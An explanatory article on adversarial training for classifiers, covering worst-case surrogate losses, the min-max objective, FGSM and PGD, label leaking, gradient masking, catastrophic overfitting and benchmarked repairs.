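# Worst-case surrogate losses in adversarial training, from the fast gradient sign method to projected gradient descent

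## From classification error to the largest loss in a ball

Adversarial training makes a classifier less likely to change its answer in response to small, deliberate changes to the input. A classifier is a program, often a neural network, that assigns a label to an input such as a photograph. Ordinary training adjusts the classifier's internal numbers, called parameters, until it labels a collection of examples well. Adversarial training replaces every example, before each adjustment, with a nearby input on which the current classifier does badly, and then adjusts the parameters using that input. Frank (2025), in *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification*, counts it among the most popular techniques for training robust classifiers.

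The method responds to a finding about image classifiers that Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues reported in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They took an image that a network labelled correctly and searched for the smallest change that would make the network output a different label of their choosing, while keeping every pixel within its legal range. They called the altered images adversarial examples. Changes too faint to notice made AlexNet, an image-recognition network of the time, label a varied set of pictures "ostrich". On MNIST, a collection of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits, changes averaging 0.058 per pixel (root mean square, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1) reduced a small network with a test error of 1.64% to zero accuracy. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, nearly twice as large, caused the same network no errors, so the direction of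 the change mattered far more than its size. Linear classifiers failed at about the same distortion, 0.062 for the most lightly regularised one. Szegedy and colleagues also trained a network on adversarial examples and reduced its error to below 1.2%, from 1.6% with ordinary regularisation, but they saw the gain only when they perturbed the outputs of each layer.

### Margins and losses

Most of the theory deals with two classes. The label y is +1 or −1, and the model outputs a real number f(x), called the score. The sign of the score is the prediction. The product y f(x) is the margin. It is positive when the prediction is right, and its absolute value is the score's distance from zero. The zero-one loss is 1 when the margin is zero or negative and 0 otherwise, so its average over the data is the error rate.

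Gradient descent, the standard way to train such models, moves the parameters a little in whatever direction lowers the loss fastest. The zero-one loss provides no such direction. Suppose an example has margin −0.3 and a small change in the parameters brings the margin to −0.29. The classifier has improved, but the loss is still 1. Likewise, at a margin of 1.5, the loss stays at 0 through any small change. The loss is a piecewise constant function of the parameters, so its gradient is zero except at the jumps, where it is undefined. For this reason, Frank describes minimising the error directly as a combinatorial problem.

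Practitioners therefore minimise a surrogate loss φ(m), a continuous, non-increasing function of the margin m. Common choices are the hinge loss max(0, 1 − m), the exponential loss e^(−m) and the logistic loss ln(1 + e^(−m)). All three are convex and never negative. At zero margin, φ(0) is 1 for the hinge and exponential losses and ln 2, about 0.693, for the logistic loss. Later, φ(0) is used as a conversion factor between surrogate loss and error.

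### The worst point in the ball

A definition of robustness must specify which changes count as small. The usual choice is a perturbation ball of radius ε, the set of all inputs x′ whose distance from x, in some norm, is at most ε. The ℓ∞ norm measures a change by its largest coordinate, so an ℓ∞ ball lets every pixel move by up to ε at once. The ℓ2 norm is Euclidean length, and the ℓ1 norm adds up the absolute changes. The choice of norm matters a good deal in high dimensions. Moving each of the 784 pixels in an MNIST image by 0.25 gives an ℓ∞ distance of 0.25 but an ℓ2 distance of 0.25 × √784 = 7. The average distortion of 0.058 in the experiment of Szegedy and colleagues corresponds to an ℓ2 distance of 1.6.

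The adversarial zero-one loss of f at (x, y) is 1 if the classifier gets any point of the ball wrong, and 0 if it gets the whole ball right. Its average over the data is the adversarial error. This loss has the same flat ground and cliffs as the ordinary one, since it depends on the parameters only through the sign of the smallest margin in the ball. It is also NP-hard to optimise for most families of classifiers, as Awasthi, Frank and colleagues (2021), in *Calibration and Consistency of Adversarial Surrogate Losses*, point out. Adversarial training replaces it with the supremum-based surrogate, the largest value that φ takes over the ball:

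sup φ(y f(x′)), over all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε.

A short identity, which Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett (2018), in *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization*, use throughout, turns this search for the largest loss into a search for the smallest margin:

sup φ(y f(x′)) = φ(inf y f(x′)).

To prove it, let m be the infimum of the margin over the ball. Every x′ in the ball has y f(x′) ≥ m, and φ never increases, so φ(y f(x′)) ≤ φ(m). The supremum is therefore at most φ(m). Now take a sequence of points in the ball whose margins approach m. Because φ is continuous, their losses approach φ(m), so the supremum is also at least φ(m), and the two sides are equal. When f is continuous, as neural network scores are, some point of the closed ball attains the smallest margin. The zero-one version of the identity requires this because the zero-one loss jumps at zero. If the margins approached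 zero without reaching it, every point would count as correct even though the infimum was zero.

A point with the smallest margin maximises the hinge, logistic and exponential losses, so the worst point does not depend on the surrogate.

The identity also shows how the surrogate controls the error. Suppose the adversarial zero-one loss at (x, y) is 1. Then the smallest margin m is zero or negative, so φ(m) ≥ φ(0), and φ(m)/φ(0) is at least 1. If the adversarial zero-one loss is 0, the ratio still cannot be negative. In both cases

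sup φ(y f(x′)) / φ(0) ≥ adversarial zero-one loss,

and averaging over the data gives the same inequality between the average surrogate and the adversarial error. An average worst-case hinge loss of 0.05, for instance, guarantees an adversarial error of at most 5% on the same data. With the logistic loss the same guarantee needs an average below 0.05 × 0.693, or about 0.035.

The bound holds in only one direction, so choosing the classifier with the lower surrogate loss can mean choosing the one with the higher adversarial error. Suppose one classifier has a worst margin of −0.05 on each of ten examples. Its average worst-case logistic loss is 0.718 and its adversarial error is 100%. A second classifier has a worst margin of 5 on nine of the examples and −10 on the last. Its adversarial error is 10%, but its average loss is 1.006, because the logistic loss grows almost linearly with the size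 of a large negative margin.

### Many classes and the min-max objective

With K classes the model outputs a score z_k for each class k and predicts the class with the highest. Yin and colleagues define the margin in this case as the score of the correct class minus the best score among the others, so that it is again positive exactly when the prediction is right. The usual training loss is the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct class. In terms of the scores it is

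L = ln(1 + Σ exp(−(z_y − z_k))), summed over all wrong classes k.

For two classes, cross-entropy is the logistic loss of the gap between the scores. For three or more, it depends on the gap to every rival, not just the margin, so the identity above no longer holds, and the point with the largest cross-entropy need not be the point with the smallest margin. Suppose there are three classes. At one point in the ball, the correct class trails one rival by 0.1 and leads the other by 10, so the prediction is wrong and the cross-entropy is 0.744. At another point in the ball, the correct class leads both rivals by 0.2, so the prediction is right, but the cross-entropy is higher, at 0.970. An attack that maximised cross-entropy perfectly would choose the second point over the first, and could report no misclassification even though the ball contains one.

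If another class scores at least as high as the correct one, at least one term in the sum is 1 or more, so L is at least ln 2. The largest cross-entropy in the ball, divided by ln 2, is therefore still an upper bound on the adversarial zero-one loss.

Adversarial training minimises the average of this worst-case loss. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the objective in the form that later work adopted, with θ for the parameters and δ for the perturbation:

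min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

The E stands for the average over the data distribution, and in practice over the training set. The inner maximisation is the attacker's problem of finding the worst perturbation of each example, and the outer minimisation is the trainer's problem of finding parameters that keep the resulting loss small. Mądry and colleagues stress that a small value of this objective amounts to a guarantee against every allowed attack. By the inequality with ln 2, the guarantee holds for an example when its worst-case cross-entropy is below 0.693, because no perturbation in the ball can then change the prediction.

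Mądry and colleagues trace objectives of this type to the statistician Abraham Wald. According to the University of St Andrews' biography *Abraham Wald*, he defined loss functions, risk functions and minimax decision rules in a 1939 paper. He returned to the minimax principle in *Statistical decision functions which minimize the maximum risk* (1945). Another biographical text at St Andrews mentions a disagreement about how much this part of his work owed to John von Neumann's 1928 paper. Wald's statistician guards against the least favourable state of the world, which determines how all the data arise. Adversarial training instead keeps the data distribution fixed and takes the maximum inside the average, so each example has its own adversary.

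### Linear models, where the worst case has a formula

For a linear score f(x) = w·x + b, one can solve the inner problem with pencil and paper. Adding a perturbation δ to the input gives the margin

y(w·(x + δ) + b) = y(w·x + b) + y w·δ,

and only the last term depends on δ. How negative that term can become depends on the dual norm of w, which Ribeiro, Schön and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Optimization Algorithms for Linear Adversarial Training*, define as the largest value of w·u over all vectors u of norm at most 1. Write it ‖w‖* and let u* be a vector that attains it. No δ of norm at most ε can push y w·δ below −ε‖w‖*, and δ = −yεu* reaches that value exactly. (The derivation in *Precise Statistical Analysis of Classification Accuracies for Adversarial Training* (2020) reaches the same result through Hölder's inequality.) The worst margin is therefore

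y(w·x + b) − ε‖w‖*,

and by the identity the supremum-based surrogate is φ of this number, with no approximation anywhere.

For an ℓ∞ ball, the dual norm is the ℓ1 norm, the sum of the absolute weights, and u* is the vector of the signs of w, so each coordinate moves by the full ε in the harmful direction. For an ℓ2 ball, the dual norm is ℓ2, and the worst perturbation points straight at the decision boundary. For an ℓ1 ball, the dual norm is the largest absolute weight, and the worst perturbation moves only that weight's coordinate, by the full ε.

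For a linear classifier with w = (2, −1) and b = 0, the input x = (1, 0.5) with label y = +1 has a clean margin of 2 × 1 − 1 × 0.5 = 1.5 and a clean logistic loss of 0.201. In an ℓ∞ ball of radius ε = 0.25, the worst perturbation is (−0.25, +0.25), which moves the input to (0.75, 0.75). The margin falls to 1.5 − 0.25 × 3 = 0.75 and the logistic loss rises to 0.387, but the adversarial zero-one loss is still 0. At ε = 0.6, the worst input is (0.4, 1.1), with margin 1.5 − 0.6 × 3 = −0.3, so the adversarial zero-one loss is 1. The logistic loss is now 0.854. Divided by ln 2, it is 1.23, which is an upper bound on the zero-one loss, as expected from the inequality.

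The same weights and input give different answers in other norms:

| Ball | Dual norm of w | Worst perturbation at ε = 0.25 | Worst margin | Logistic loss | Radius at which the margin reaches zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 3 | (−0.25, 0.25) | 0.75 | 0.387 | 0.50 |
| ℓ2 | 2.236 | (−0.224, 0.112) | 0.941 | 0.329 | 0.67 |
| ℓ1 | 2 | (−0.25, 0) | 1.00 | 0.313 | 0.75 |

The last column is the clean margin divided by the dual norm. Li, Fang and colleagues (2019) note in *Inductive Bias of Gradient Descent based Adversarial Training on Separable Data* that this ratio is the distance from x to the decision boundary in the norm of the ball. A correctly classified example is robust exactly when that distance exceeds ε.

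In two dimensions the damage looks modest, but it grows with the number of inputs. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy observed in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) that an ℓ∞ perturbation of size ε can shift a linear score by ε times the number of inputs times the average size of a weight. For 784 pixels and ε = 0.25, the shift is 196 times the average weight size. Their logistic regression model for telling threes from sevens in MNIST had an error rate of 1.6% on clean images and 99% on images perturbed at this radius. If the perturbed pixels must stay within the legal brightness range, the adversary has fewer options and the formula gives only an upper bound on the shift.

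The outer problem is convex whenever φ is convex. For each fixed δ, the loss φ(y(w·(x + δ) + b)) is then a convex function of w and b, and the maximum of a collection of convex functions is convex. Every local minimum of the training objective, the average of φ(y(w·x + b) − ε‖w‖*) over the examples, is therefore a global minimum.

The running example shows how the outer minimisation changes the weights. At ε = 0.6 the worst margin under an ℓ∞ ball is w₁ + 0.5w₂ − 0.6(|w₁| + |w₂|). Moving w₂ towards zero raises this margin whatever its sign, because the second feature has size 0.5 and the adversary can change that feature by 0.6. Replacing w = (2, −1) by (2, 0) raises the worst margin from −0.3 to 0.8 and cuts the logistic loss from 0.854 to 0.371. At ε = 0.25, a positive w₂ still raises the worst margin. Ribeiro and colleagues describe the general tendency for linear regression, where ℓ∞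 adversarial training resembles the Lasso, which adds an ℓ1 penalty to the loss and drives many weights to exactly zero.

The resemblance is limited because the penalty here sits inside φ, where a large margin can make its effect very small. If the weights (2, −1) are multiplied by four and ε stays at 0.25, the clean margin becomes 6 and the worst margin 3. The adversary then raises the logistic loss by only 0.046, compared with 0.185 before, whereas an ordinary ℓ1 penalty, added outside the loss, would have quadrupled. Goodfellow and colleagues described this difference and also saw it in practice. Maxout networks (a type of neural network) trained well on MNIST with adversarial examples at ε = 0.25, while an ℓ1 penalty on the first layer with a coefficient of only 0.0025 left the training error stuck above 5%. Their printed formula for adversarial logistic regression multiplies the ε term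 by y, which is correct for y = +1 but would make the perturbation lower the loss for y = −1.

Whether a penalty inside the loss behaves like one added outside it depends on ε. For data that a linear boundary can separate, Li and colleagues compare ε with the largest distance that any such boundary can keep from every example. When ε is below that distance, their objective, which uses the exponential loss, can approach zero, but only as the weights grow without limit. When ε is above it, some balls always cross the boundary, and the objective has a single finite minimiser, which also solves ordinary training with an explicit norm penalty of suitable strength.

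Robust training can be exactly equivalent to adding a penalty outside the loss if all the examples share one perturbation budget. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, proved that the support vector machine, a classifier that minimises hinge loss plus a norm penalty on the weights w, solves a robust optimisation problem. In the formulation given in *Gaussian Robust Classification* (2011), the shared budget is λ. If some example has a margin below 1, the adversary can use the whole budget on it and raise the total hinge loss by λ times the norm of w, which is the support vector machine's penalty. In adversarial training, each example has its own full budget ε, so the adversary can raise the loss on all of them at once.

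Even in the linear case, the objective is not smooth, because the dual norm has kinks. The ℓ1 norm, for example, has no derivative where a weight is zero, and ℓ∞ training pulls the weights towards zero. On such non-smooth functions, the error of gradient descent shrinks like 1/√k after k steps. Ribeiro and colleagues recover the faster 1/k rate by replacing ε‖w‖* with an extra variable constrained to be at least that large, which leaves a smooth function to minimise over a convex set.

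With K > 2 classes, the closed form still holds for the margin but not for the cross-entropy. The smallest gap between the scores of the correct class y and another class k in an ℓ∞ ball of radius ε is (w_y − w_k)·x − ε‖w_y − w_k‖₁, where w_k holds the weights of class k. The minimum of these gaps over k is the exact worst-case margin. Yin and colleagues use this expression in their multiclass bound. The cross-entropy depends on the gaps to all the other classes, and a single perturbation usually cannot minimize them all. Substituting the smallest gaps into the cross-entropy formula therefore gives an upper bound that generally exceeds the supremum.

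### Where non-linear models lose the formula

Non-linear models break this exactness in three places: finding the supremum, differentiating it, and relating its minimum to the adversarial error.

A network with one input and two hidden units is enough to show the trouble with finding it. Let

f(x) = 0.2 + 0.2 max(0, x + 1) − 4 max(0, x − 0.3),

and take x = 0, y = +1 and ε = 0.5. The margin at x is 0.4 and the slope there is +0.2, so the linear formula places the worst point at the left end of the interval, with margin 0.3. The true worst point is the right end, where the third term has switched on and the margin is −0.3. The loss at the left end is 0.554, which is 0.80 after division by ln 2, although the adversarial zero-one loss is 1. The upper bound has failed, because it holds for the supremum and not for the loss at whichever point a search happens to return. Yin and colleagues make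 the general point that a single hidden layer already turns the inner problem into the maximisation of a non-concave function, on which a local search can stop short of the top.

The supremum is also harder to differentiate for the small network than for a linear score. With a linear score and an ℓ∞ ball, the worst perturbation depends only on the signs of the weights. It therefore stays the same when non-zero weights change slightly, and the gradient of the objective is the ordinary loss gradient at the perturbed input. In the small network, the worst point can jump. If training reduced the coefficient 4 to 1, both ends of the interval would have margin 0.3, and any further reduction would move the worst point from the right end to the left. A gradient taken at the wrong end can also fail to correct the cause of the failure. At x′ = −0.5 the third term is zero, and so is the derivative of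 the loss with respect to its coefficient, so a training step based on that gradient would leave the coefficient unchanged. The outer problem is also no longer convex, so even correct gradients may lead to a poor solution.

Even if both optimisation problems could be solved exactly, minimising the surrogate might not minimise the adversarial error. Calibration requires that minimising the one also minimises the other, example by example. Awasthi and colleagues prove that, under general assumptions, supremum-based surrogates built from a convex φ are not calibrated for one-layer networks or for generalised linear models. In a generalised linear model, the score is a non-decreasing function of w·x plus a constant, and the smallest margin in the ball still has a closed form.

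## One gradient step: the fast gradient sign method

The fastest way to search a perturbation ball is to treat the loss as linear inside it. A simple formula gives the point where a linear function reaches its maximum over the ball, and computing it takes one gradient. Goodfellow and colleagues built the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) on this idea. They argued that neural networks are close enough to linear that a perturbation designed for a linear model should damage them too.

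### Deriving the step

Write g for the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, ∇ₓL(θ, x, y). For a small perturbation δ, the first-order Taylor expansion is

L(θ, x + δ, y) ≈ L(θ, x, y) + g·δ.

The parameters and the label stay fixed, so the attacker only has to make g·δ as large as possible. This is the linear problem solved earlier, with g in place of the weights. In an ℓ∞ ball the answer is again to move every coordinate by the full ε, now in the direction of the gradient's sign:

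δ = ε sign(g),

and the expansion predicts that the loss will rise by ε‖g‖₁. The ℓ2 step is δ = εg/‖g‖₂, which has length ε and points straight along the gradient, and the ℓ1 step spends the whole budget on the coordinate with the largest gradient. With a linear score all three steps are exact.

Lyu, Huang and Liang (2015), in *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples*, obtained all of these steps from one formula. For the ℓp norm, with q defined by 1/p + 1/q = 1, the best perturbation is

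δᵢ = ε sign(gᵢ) (|gᵢ| / ‖g‖_q)^(1/(p−1)).

Substituting the maximising perturbation into the expansion turns the inner maximisation into a penalty, so the training objective becomes L(θ, x, y) + ε‖g‖_q. For a linear score with margin m, the penalty equals ε|φ′(m)|‖w‖*. If φ is convex, the linearised loss never exceeds the exact one. Lyu and colleagues preferred p = 2 because the ℓ1 norm of the gradient, which corresponds to FGSM, does not penalise all directions equally.

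The expansion leaves out a curvature term, which is roughly half the second derivative of the loss along the step times the squared Euclidean length of the step. For MNIST at ε = 0.25, the sign step has a squared length of 49, so even slight curvature can outweigh the linear term.

### Training on the perturbed inputs

One round of FGSM training on a batch of examples goes as follows.

1. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to each input, using the current parameters.
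2. Move every input coordinate by ε in the direction of the gradient's sign, and clip to the legal range if there is one.
3. Compute the loss at the perturbed inputs and update the parameters by its gradient, treating the perturbations as constants.

Each round takes two forward and two backward passes through the network, so training takes about twice as long as usual. Goodfellow and colleagues also kept the clean examples, and minimised

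αL(θ, x, y) + (1 − α)L(θ, x + ε sign(g), y)

with α = 0.5, an initial guess that they never tuned. Mixing in the clean loss weakens the guarantee, even where FGSM finds the true maximum. Since the clean loss cannot be negative, the worst-case loss may be as much as twice the mixture, and the bound on the adversarial error doubles with it.

"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" tested FGSM on MNIST with maxout networks and ε = 0.25. Without adversarial training, a maxout network misclassified 89.4% of FGSM examples, with an average confidence of 97.6%. Adversarial training reduced that error to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size had almost no effect. The error was 86.2% when each pixel moved by ε in a random direction, and 90.4% when it moved by a random amount up to ε.

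Adversarial training also improved accuracy on clean images, lowering the test error from 0.94% to 0.84%. Enlarging the layers from 240 units to 1,600 and stopping training according to the error on adversarial validation images lowered it further, to an average of 0.782% over five runs. Without adversarial training, the larger network had an error of 1.14%.

The 17.9% error rate is for the same one-step attack that produced the training examples. The trained network made slightly more errors, 19.6%, on FGSM examples computed on the original, undefended network. An attacker who knows a network's parameters should do at least as well as one who uses perturbations from a different network, so this small reversal may mean that the trained network's own gradients had become unreliable for finding its weaknesses.

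Goodfellow and colleagues mentioned the min-max reading of their method only in passing. Three papers from November 2015, including the one by Lyu and colleagues, started from that reading two years before Mądry and colleagues did. Shaham, Yamada and Negahban (2015), in *Understanding Adversarial Training*, took the objective from robust optimisation, which looks for solutions that perform well in the worst case of uncertain data. They replaced both the inner and the outer problem with single gradient steps and trained on perturbed examples alone.

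Shaham and colleagues tested this on 1,203 perturbed MNIST images that an ordinary network got wrong. After adversarial training with ℓ∞ steps, the network classified 79.96% of them correctly, compared with 76.55% for ℓ2 steps and 33.83% for ℓ1 steps, which change a single pixel. Accuracy on clean images rose from 99.09% to 99.33% with the ℓ∞ steps. The 1,203 images came from the ordinary network, so accuracy on them measures resistance to perturbations made for another network. Shaham and colleagues also attacked each adversarially trained network with FGSM computed from its own parameters and found it harder to fool than the original, but they tried no stronger attack.

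Huang, Xu and colleagues (2015), in *Learning with a Strong Adversary*, linearised the network's output probabilities instead of its loss. For each wrong class j, they computed the shortest perturbation that would make the linearised probability of j equal to that of the correct class. They then moved in the direction of the shortest of these perturbations. This attack moves toward a decision boundary, so it is closer to the zero-one loss, but it needs a gradient for every class. With ℓ2 perturbations of length 1.5, it reduced a small MNIST network's accuracy to 7.4%, compared with 20.1% for a step along the loss gradient and 28.7% for a sign step of the same ℓ2 length.

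For training, Huang and colleagues used the loss-based step, which takes less computation. Their networks reached 86.2% accuracy against the boundary attack, compared with 83.6% for Goodfellow's mixed objective. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, their method raised accuracy against the same attack from 41.0% to 75.0% at length 0.5. But batch normalisation, a common technique for stabilising training that is not meant as a defence, achieved 73.8% without any adversarial examples. Batch normalisation may have made the network that much more robust, or it may have made the network harder to linearise, and a one-step attack cannot distinguish between these explanations.

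### A step that jumps over the error

A single bend in the margin is enough to defeat FGSM. Take an input with one coordinate, a ball of radius ε = 1, and a margin that depends on the perturbation as

m(δ) = 0.2 − 2δ + 2δ².

At δ = 0 the margin is 0.2 and its slope is −2, so the loss increases with δ there and FGSM steps to δ = 1. The linear approximation gives a margin of −1.8 at δ = 1, but the actual margin is 0.2 − 2 + 2 = 0.2, the same as at the start. The logistic loss is therefore 0.598 at both points, and the attack finds no misclassification. At δ = 0.5, however, the margin is −0.3 and the loss is 0.854. The classifier is wrong for every δ between 0.113 and 0.887, more than three quarters of the step.

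FGSM would have succeeded with half the budget, because a step of 0.5 lands on the worst point. Enlarging the ball never lowers the true worst-case loss, but it can lower the loss that FGSM reaches. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) found a similar problem in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*. Networks they trained with a fixed ε became robust only at that value, so they drew a new ε at random for each training example.

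In a network that has not been trained against FGSM, a bend like this arises by chance. Training against FGSM encourages such bends, because lowering the loss at the point where the step lands lowers the training objective, whether or not the loss falls in the rest of the ball.

### Label leaking

Kurakin and colleagues were the first to apply adversarial training to ImageNet, a collection of photographs far larger and more varied than MNIST. They trained Inception v3, an image-recognition network, for 150,000 iterations, replacing 16 of the 32 images in each batch with perturbed versions. One network trained on FGSM examples classified 76.6% of clean validation images correctly. It scored 88.7% on FGSM examples with ε = 8 (on a pixel scale of 0 to 255), so the attack made the images easier for it to classify.

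This effect, which Kurakin and colleagues call label leaking, occurs because the formula for the step uses the true label. With a linear score, the perturbation is −yε sign(w), which is the same pattern for every example of a class and its negative for the other class. A model that learns to recognise the pattern can predict the label from it without using the original image. In a deep network the pattern varies with the image, but Kurakin and colleagues believe that it stays simple enough to learn.

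Two comparisons support them. The effect vanished when the attack did not use the true label, and also when it took many steps, which made its outcome less predictable. Their preferred one-step attack moves towards the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability. As expected, a network trained and tested with this attack scored higher on clean images (77.3%) than on perturbed ones (73.4% at ε = 8). The MNIST network of Goodfellow and colleagues also leaked labels, but only 79 out of 10,000 at ε = 0.3, too few to notice among the errors that the perturbations caused.

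### Gradient masking

Removing the label from the attack did not make the ImageNet networks robust. In a separate run with least-likely-class training, accuracy against the one-step attack at ε = 16 rose from 29.5% to 73.9%. But when Kurakin and colleagues applied the same attack repeatedly in small steps, a network trained this way scored 1.5%, compared with 0.7% for an ordinary network. Against an iterated version of FGSM, it scored slightly lower than the ordinary network, 23.2% compared with 25.9%.

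Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, explained the gap by noting that the one-step objective has two kinds of minimum. In one, no point in the ball has a high loss, and the network is robust. In the other, which they call degenerate, high-loss points remain, but the loss surface curves so sharply around each example that a single gradient step no longer reaches them. If the network is flexible enough, the training loss is near zero at both.

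The one-dimensional margin shows how training can move towards the degenerate kind. Let the coefficient of δ² be a parameter b, so that m(δ) = 0.2 − 2δ + bδ². At b = 0 the margin is linear, FGSM finds the true worst point, and the logistic loss there is 1.953. Raising b to 4 lifts the margin at δ = 1 to 2.2 and cuts the FGSM loss to 0.105. The classifier is still wrong at δ = 0.25, where the margin is −0.05, so the example is not robust, as it would be if 0.105 were the largest loss in the ball.

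Tramèr and colleagues looked for the same thing in the adversarially trained Inception v3. On 1,000 test images, they compared the losses reached by the one-step attack and an iterative attack. The one-step attack reached 19% of the iterative attack's loss on an ordinary network and 7% on the trained one. (They write that the attack gets "within 19%" of the optimum, but only the reading as a ratio fits their conclusion.) The cosine similarity between the one-step and iterative perturbations, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular, fell from 0.13 in the ordinary network to 0.02 in the trained one. The average gradient was larger in the trained network, 0.17 compared with 0.10, so the loss surface had not simply gone flat.

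The reversal is clearer here than on MNIST. One-step examples computed from the adversarially trained network's own parameters made it misclassify 26.6% of 10,000 images, while examples computed from four other networks made it misclassify 35.2% to 36.3%. The ordinary Inception v3 showed the normal pattern, misclassifying 69.6% of its own examples and at most 43.8% of those from other networks. The adversarially trained network's examples were also weaker against other networks. An ordinary Inception v4 misclassified 31.1% of them, compared with 39.2% of those from the ordinary Inception v3. Adversarial training had therefore weakened the attack itself as well as changed the network's response to it, an effect researchers call gradient masking.

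As a remedy, Tramèr and colleagues proposed taking some of the training perturbations from other networks, which stay fixed while the new one trains. The new network cannot weaken these perturbations because they do not depend on its parameters. Networks trained this way resisted perturbations from other networks well, and one won the first round of a 2017 competition on defences. Tramèr and colleagues do not claim that the method protects against an attacker who knows the network's parameters.

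### Catastrophic overfitting

On smaller datasets, training on one-step examples can suddenly fail partway through. Accuracy against projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that takes many small gradient steps inside the ball, climbs for a number of epochs (passes through the training data) and then drops to nearly zero. Meanwhile, accuracy against FGSM stays high or rises. Wong, Rice and Kolter described this failure, called catastrophic overfitting, in *Fast is better than free* (2020).

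Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, recorded the collapse in a ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, trained on CIFAR-10 with FGSM and ε = 8/255. In one run, the network's accuracy against ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% within a single epoch. Three runs with different random seeds all collapsed between epochs 19 and 21.

Pan then saved the weights every 100 batches and found that most of the damage occurred between two consecutive checkpoints. PGD accuracy fell from 44% to 11%, while accuracy on clean images rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine between the training perturbation and the PGD perturbation fell from 0.82 to 0.00, the same symptom that Tramèr and colleagues had measured on ImageNet. After the collapse, robust accuracy under a three-step PGD attack was still 86%, so a weak test would have missed the failure.

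The collapse was not quite simultaneous across images. About 16% of the images that were robust beforehand lost their robustness at least 100 batches before the median image did. These early images tended to have smaller clean margins. A second, independently trained network lost robustness on the images in a somewhat similar order (rank correlation 0.48).

Pan attributes the collapse to noise that moves the weights in a direction along which the training loss has almost no gradient, so training doesn't push them back. Pan kept an exponential moving average of the weights, which changes slowly, and the averaged network maintained 44–46% PGD accuracy throughout the collapse. On the straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones, the training loss changed by no more than 7.5%, but the network lost 69–77% of its robustness.

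This account differs from one in which training moves toward a degenerate minimum, because Pan found no lower training loss at the collapsed end of the measured path. Both accounts can still be right, since Tramèr and colleagues showed that a degenerate solution with low training loss exists for flexible models, and Pan measured only a short part of one path into the collapse.

Pan's measurements are stronger than the theory offered to explain them. In one informal proposition, Pan treats the drift as random and concludes that averaging shrinks it towards zero. But the running average of a random walk also grows without limit, with about a third of the walk's variance. A simpler explanation for the average's stability is that it changes slowly. With the decay rate Pan used, only 5% of its weight comes from the latest 100 batches. This explanation would also fit the published training curves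 that Pan examined for other methods, in which the average sometimes collapsed too, 6 to 24 epochs after the weights did.

Other recent accounts describe what the collapsed network has learned. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares it to a network with a backdoor, which responds to a planted trigger pattern instead of the image. This is close to Kurakin and colleagues' explanation of label leaking. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that the network almost completely loses the features that several classes share. These accounts are compatible with each other and with Pan's, but none reliably predicts which run will fail. The only warning Pan found was a decline in the cosine over the 200 to 300 batches before the drop, which is less than one epoch.

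### Repairs

Wong, Rice and Kolter's own fix was a random start. The attacker moves to a random point in the ball, computes the gradient there, takes the sign step, and clips the result back into the ball. *SORA* (2026) credits them with showing that this can prevent the collapse. In the one-dimensional example with b = 2, plain FGSM always lands at δ = 1. With a start drawn uniformly from [−1, 1] and a step of size 1, the attack lands on a misclassified point whenever the start lies between −0.887 and −0.113, which happens in 39% of draws. Training would then regularly include misclassified points, though most draws would still miss them. A later variant, N-FGSM, draws larger noise and skips the clipping.

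Gradient alignment, which Andriushchenko and Flammarion proposed in 2020, directly discourages the bend in the loss by adding a penalty when the input gradients at neighbouring points point in different directions. In the example, the gradient at δ = 0 points right and the gradient anywhere beyond δ = 0.5 points left, so their cosine is −1, which gives the largest penalty. The penalty takes a lot of computation because the trainer must differentiate a gradient.

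Local linearity methods also penalise the bend, but they measure it by the difference between the loss and a linear approximation to it. At δ = 1 in the example, the linear prediction of the loss is 1.498 and the actual loss is 0.598, a gap of 0.9. ELLE, a 2024 method of this type, was designed to prevent the collapse with less computation.

*FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) retrained these methods and many others with the same networks, schedules and data. The table gives the mean and standard deviation, over three runs, of accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks. CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet are harder datasets with more classes. LIET, a 2025 method, removes label information during training. The last row is multi-step training with averaged weights, which is the fairest comparison because the one-step methods also used weight averaging.

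| Training method | CIFAR-10 (%) | CIFAR-100 (%) | Tiny-ImageNet (%) | Seconds on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain FGSM | 37.28 ± 0.30 | 16.62 ± 0.54 | 14.87 ± 3.77 | 1,996 |
| Random start | 43.09 ± 5.33 | 21.42 ± 2.24 | 16.33 ± 0.67 | 1,902 |
| N-FGSM | 47.77 ± 0.41 | 24.86 ± 0.46 | 18.79 ± 0.08 | 1,941 |
| Gradient alignment | 47.99 ± 0.62 | 25.37 ± 0.14 | 17.87 ± 0.19 | 5,612 |
| Local linearity (ELLE) | 32.46 ± 25.27 | 21.21 ± 2.37 | 18.81 ± 0.21 | 2,943 |
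| LIET | 49.99 ± 0.15 | 26.64 ± 0.13 | 19.88 ± 0.09 | 2,605 |
| Multi-step PGD, averaged weights | 50.49 ± 0.15 | 26.90 ± 0.17 | 19.77 ± 0.16 | 7,027 |

A random start helps on average, but results vary widely between runs. N-FGSM does better with the same amount of computation, and performs about as well as gradient alignment in roughly a third of the time. On Tiny-ImageNet, gradient alignment took longer than multi-step training (35,944 seconds versus 28,573), which removes the reason for using a one-step method. LIET comes within half a percentage point of multi-step training on both CIFAR datasets and slightly exceeds it on Tiny-ImageNet, in well under half the time.

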